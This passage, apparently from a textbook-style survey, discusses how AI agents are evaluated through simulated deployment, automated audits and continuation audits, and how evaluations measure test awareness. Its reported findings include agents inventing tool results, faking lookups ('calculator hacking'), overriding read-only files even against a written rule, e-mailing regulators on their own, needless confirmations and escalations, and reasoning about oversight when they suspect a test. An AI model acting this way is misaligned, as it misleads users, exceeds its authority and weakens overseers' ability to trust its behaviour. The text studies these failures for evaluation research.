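| Harm | Another customer's data revealed in four runs, across three tasks; no double refunds |
| Scoring | The rules, the judge's model and prompt, and its errors on labelled passes and failures |
| Baselines | Do-nothing agent 0%; scripted correct solution 100% |

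The report should give two upper bounds for the rate of double refunds, about 0.3% if all 960 runs count as independent and 2.5% if only the 120 tasks do. The shop should also keep the full trajectories, with the exact version of the scoring code, so that it can rescore the old runs when somebody finds an error in an answer key.

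## Comparing simulated runs with real use

A report on Ruth's shop gives an agent's success rate with a margin of error, but that margin applies only to the simulated shop. The human studies of simulated users checked only one part of such an environment. To check the whole environment, a builder can test whether a judge can tell complete simulated runs from real ones. The builder can also test whether the simulation correctly predicts what happens after release, such as how often the agent will announce a refund it has not made.

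### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested forecasts of this kind on ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that borrows its users from real conversations:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
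2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misconduct that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misconduct and have a language model count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, use the same grading prompts on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

If the shop had real logs, the opening sampled from one conversation might end with the customer's "yes, only the lamp", and the new agent would write the next reply. This method needs no simulated customer, so it avoids the faults of simulated users, but it measures only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

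The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal details automatically removed. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study tracked 20 kinds of misconduct. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

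### How good the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, with the rates after release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

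The correlation is weaker evidence for the simulation's accuracy than it looks, because some kinds of misconduct are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since the previous model.

Predicting whether a kind of misconduct will become more or less common is harder. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For harmful content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all tracked kinds of misconduct, including those the usual test does not cover, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

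For the rates themselves, the team compared two forecasts for GPT-5.4, the simulation's and the previous model's rate carried forward. They scored each with a loss function:

L = −[r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and r is the rate after release. L is lowest when p equals r. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it did not beat last period's rates overall. These six examples show why, in cases per 100,000 replies:

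| Misconduct | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

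In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation and behaves as if it had looked something up. The simulation's forecast of the calculator hacking rate was 21 times too low, whereas the previous period's rate would have been only about three times too low. Across all categories, the simulation had a higher average loss than a forecast based on the previous period's rates. Common misconduct weighs heavily in that average, so leaving out fabricated facts alone would have given the simulation the lower loss. Leaving out invented tool results, the category it forecast best, would have put it further behind.

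The simulation is most useful for kinds of misconduct whose rates change substantially. Its predictions were more accurate than simply assuming last period's rate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

Williams and colleagues filed their first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and filed a second set six weeks later. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to them. But the figures above come from the second set, which OpenAI would not have had when it decided on the release. The first set did not beat last period's rates either, and its advantage over the usual test could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

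The method can also find misconduct that nobody expected. If the automated search had been run on GPT-5.1 before its release, it would have found calculator hacking. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, and the bounds on rare harms in the previous section also apply here.

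### Environment or conversations?

A wrong forecast can have two causes. The simulated environment may differ from the real one, or people may bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own conversations. That gives three rates:

- **A:** GPT-5.4 in the simulation, on openings from the previous model's conversations. This is the forecast.
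- **B:** GPT-5.4 in the simulation, on openings from its own conversations.
- **C:** GPT-5.4 in real use.

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A and B differ only in the conversations, while B and C differ only in the environment. The errors from these two differences can partly cancel. For example, with invented rates of A = 12, B = 24 and C = 16, the error from the conversations halves the forecast and the error from the environment raises it by half, so the forecast (A) is only 25% below the real rate (C).

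The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

Before a release, a builder can measure how much the environment contributes to the gap between simulated and real results by running the current agent in simulation on openings from its own real conversations. Suppose a shop's agent falsely announces a refund in 40 of 10,000 real replies but only 10 of 10,000 simulated ones. The agent and the openings are the same, so the simulation must lack something that leads to these false claims, such as slow or missing tool replies.

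The conversations are harder to control. Misconduct rates usually varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed its standing instructions. So recent conversations are probably a better sample than a long history.

Outside testers have no access to such logs. Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With these older conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the method still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

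### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A chat reply may need one web search, whereas a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. To keep the unreleased model away from live systems, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, as ToolEmu did, and gave this simulator four aids:

- **The original trajectory:** if the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a failure. This helps less when the new agent takes a different route.
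- **The matching code:** a container holds the project's files as they were at the time of the conversation. The simulator can run commands there if they don't need a network.
- **Past tool replies:** the simulator can search a database of calls and replies from other conversations to see what a tool's answers look like.
- **Read-only services:** it can look things up on the company's network without changing anything.

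The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original sessions. In the simulated runs, GPT-5.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4 imitated the tools. GPT-5.4 also acted as the judge. It saw the opening of a session with both the real and the simulated ending, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

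OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though almost always in minor ways. For example, it sometimes treated existing work as its own or began changing code when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI describes the chat version of the method as experimental and warns of sometimes significant bias. Removing personal details may also have distorted the results by making honest replies look like fabricated facts.

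### A convincing run can still give a wrong forecast

A score of 49.5% means that the judge could hardly tell the endings apart. It does not mean that the simulation gives the right rate of misconduct, because a judge comparing pairs barely notices rare events. Suppose that 1% of real sessions contain a tool failure that leads the agent to delete someone's files, and the simulator never produces this failure. A judge that recognises every one of these sessions as real and guesses on the others picks the real session

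0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5%

of the time. The simulation passes for real in the other 49.5%, the same score as OpenAI's simulator, yet it forecasts that the agent will never delete anything.

The judge may also miss the simulator's mistakes, because GPT-5.4 was used for both and the team tuned both sets of instructions over eight rounds. The simulator could also copy results from the original session, so a reply could look right even if the simulator couldn't handle a new call.

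A correct forecast is stronger evidence because the misconduct rate after release does not depend on a model's judgment of what looks real. This evidence is incomplete for the coding sessions. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misconduct rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. That supports the environment, but Williams and colleagues do not compare the forecasts for GPT-5.5 with its behavior after release.

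### When the agent can tell it is a test

Realism still matters because an agent may behave differently if it recognises that a run is a test. Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition, stated or detectable, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They gave whole trajectories to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the agent's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

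| Measure | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy classifies the trajectory as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The agent states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The agent reasons about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The ordinary tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt the agent to deceive. The fresh copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as questions worded like exam questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it misjudged often involved homework or people trying out what the model could do.

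Simulated conversations were close to real ones, with 5.1% classified as tests. This was the easiest case to simulate because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own real conversations and only the last reply was new. In an environment like Ruth's shop, everything is invented, so there is no real conversation to continue.

The three measures also mean different things. The first shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, so 98.9% does not mean that the agent thought about being tested in nearly every run. The second does not count an agent that notices the test but never writes that down. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, whose work on realism comes next, treat these two kinds of measure as likely upper and lower limits on how often agents notice they are being tested.

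Real work can also look like a test to an agent. According to a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in both real and simulated runs, tool errors and unexpected changes, such as a file someone else has edited, prompt models to mention being tested. A builder who injects faults into the shop should therefore compare the agent's suspicions of being tested there with its suspicions in real conversations that also contain faults.

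### More realistic audits

Many safety tests have no real conversation to start from. In an automated audit, one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays both the user and the tools, while the model under test works as the agent. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make such audits harder to recognise. They measured the result with the realism win rate:

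realism win rate = pairs in which the judge finds the audit more realistic / all pairs

Each pair consists of an audit and a real trajectory, and the judge is another copy of the model under test. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge finds audits and real trajectories equally realistic on average.

The first method, critique refinement, improves every message and tool reply before the agent sees it. The auditor writes a draft, and a copy of the model under test points out what looks artificial. The auditor then revises the draft, and another copy picks the version it finds more realistic. The main experiment put four drafts through two rounds each and used the best one.

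| Model under test | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The second method, for coding agents, runs the model inside software that developers really use, such as Claude Code, so the instructions and tool descriptions are authentic. This raised Sonnet's rate on coding audits from 9% to 21%. Using both methods together gave the highest rate for every model, but GPT-5.5's was still only 9%.

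Some of the remaining difference could come from the tasks, since audits often involve dramatic situations such as a chance to sabotage a rival. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore gave the auditor the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions and had it simulate the rest. Even then, the better method left Sonnet and Opus below 20%, and the simulated work itself still looked artificial.

Making the audits more realistic also changed what they measured. GPT-5.5 did fewer worrying things in the refined audits than in the ordinary ones, while Sonnet did more. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misconduct was drastic action, such as e-mailing a regulator, after it had found wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The refined audits seldom created that situation and more often contained a harmful request hidden in routine work, which Sonnet more often went along with.

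The refined audits can also depart from the scenario they were meant to test. For GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. In the shop, a reviewer might say that a customer who asks for a second refund looks suspicious, and the auditor might then remove the request the test was about. A builder needs to check after each revision that the intended situation still occurs.

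### Continuing real sessions

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) combines real openings with an invented continuation to look for overeagerness, which means doing more than the user has authorised. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more prone to this than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks.

Lim and Neo took 100 coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-Chat. For each scenario, a language model chose a natural place to cut the session. An auditor then played the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges, steering towards one of three situations:

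- The user only asks questions, so the agent has no reason to change anything.
- The agent's password fails, and a colleague's password is in a nearby file.
- The file that the agent has to edit turns out to be read-only.

Across three models, this produced 900 audits. In a sample of 90, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they continued and 0.29 for audits invented from scratch. The agent never stated outright that it was in a test, but it expressed uncertainty in five of the 900 audits. Three of the five involved the read-only file, and in two of those three, Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the lock was part of a test.

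The comparison favours continued sessions because the judge saw the real opening as well as the invented ending. An audit that starts with several real turns will look realistic even if its last three turns do not. The 90 audits also came from only ten sessions. A stricter test would show the judge two endings of the same session, as OpenAI did.

The agents overrode the read-only setting in 87 to 94% of runs. They may have been trying in good faith to fix what looked like a mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated the scenario with a written rule against editing or unlocking read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still overrode the setting in 13 of 100 runs. As with injected faults, these rates don't measure how often agents would do this in daily work, because the auditor created the temptation in every run.

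### A bank's agent in simulation and in service

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of test the shop's builder would most like to see, in which a customer-service agent is tried in a simulation and then with real customers. The tests were for Nubank, a bank whose agents help customers in Brazil with their cards. The researchers used Snowglobe, a simulator that plays the customers and writes the tools' replies. Two of them work for Guardrails AI, the company that makes Snowglobe.

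The first test compared simulated conversations with real ones for four versions of an agent that Nubank had already used. Each version had 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones. A language model marked every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent had checked the customer's details. The table shows the average share of failures. "Plain prompts" refers to a simpler simulator made from two instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol, one for the customer and one for the tools.

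| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Testing with the plain prompts put the best version last. Snowglobe's correlation with the real scores was 0.74, which the paper calls high, but this is based on only four versions. Snowglobe ordered five of the six pairs correctly, and a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six.

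The simulated conversations did not look real. The typical simulated customer wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Seven experts read 100 conversations and correctly sorted 77 of them into real and simulated. Snowglobe did poorly on the first kind of test and moderately well on the second, so a simulation can help to choose between versions even when people can tell it from real use.

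Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop a new agent that handles more kinds of card request. The simulation caught several faults before any customer met them:

- Three revisions made the agent pass customers to human staff unnecessarily in 29 to 34% of conversations, compared with 22% before the changes. A fourth lowered this to 16%, and Nubank chose that one.
- One way of running a model lacked the part that turns its output into tool calls.
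- A cheaper candidate, the open model Qwen3.5, failed to look up the information it needed in 35% of conversations, compared with 2% for the model in use. The team improved its instructions before trying it on customers.

Nubank then ran two live experiments in which it divided real customers between two agents. The self-service rate is the share of sessions that customers finish without asking for a person. The recommendation score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who are dissatisfied.

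| Live comparison | Self-service rate | Recommendation score |
|---|---|---|
| New agent against the older card agent | +4.9 points | +36.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 against the model in use | +8.8 points | −1.2 points, which could be chance |

These results are good for the bank, but they test the simulation's forecasts only loosely. The first experiment compared the new agent with an older one that had different tools and a narrower job, whereas the simulation had compared revisions of the new agent. Nobody checked whether the simulated drop in unnecessary transfers, from 22% to 16%, also occurred with real customers. The second experiment comes closer to testing the forecasts because it compared the same two models as the simulation, but the team had revised Qwen's instructions after the reported simulation, and the live measures differed from the simulated ones.

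The paper also reports no live tests of revisions rejected in simulation, so some of them may have been good. A builder could check by giving a harmless but low-scoring version to a small group of customers.

With the simulation, Nubank also developed each version in 4.4 days instead of 21.2. Some of that speedup may have come from experience with the first agent.

The simulated tools limited what Nubank could learn. Snowglobe keeps no database, and the model that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls, using a partial record of that customer's situation and rules for keeping its answers consistent. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the bank's own systems untested, including their speed, their stored records and the side effects of each call. For example, every simulated conversation could look correct even if the real card system sent two replacement cards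 after one request.
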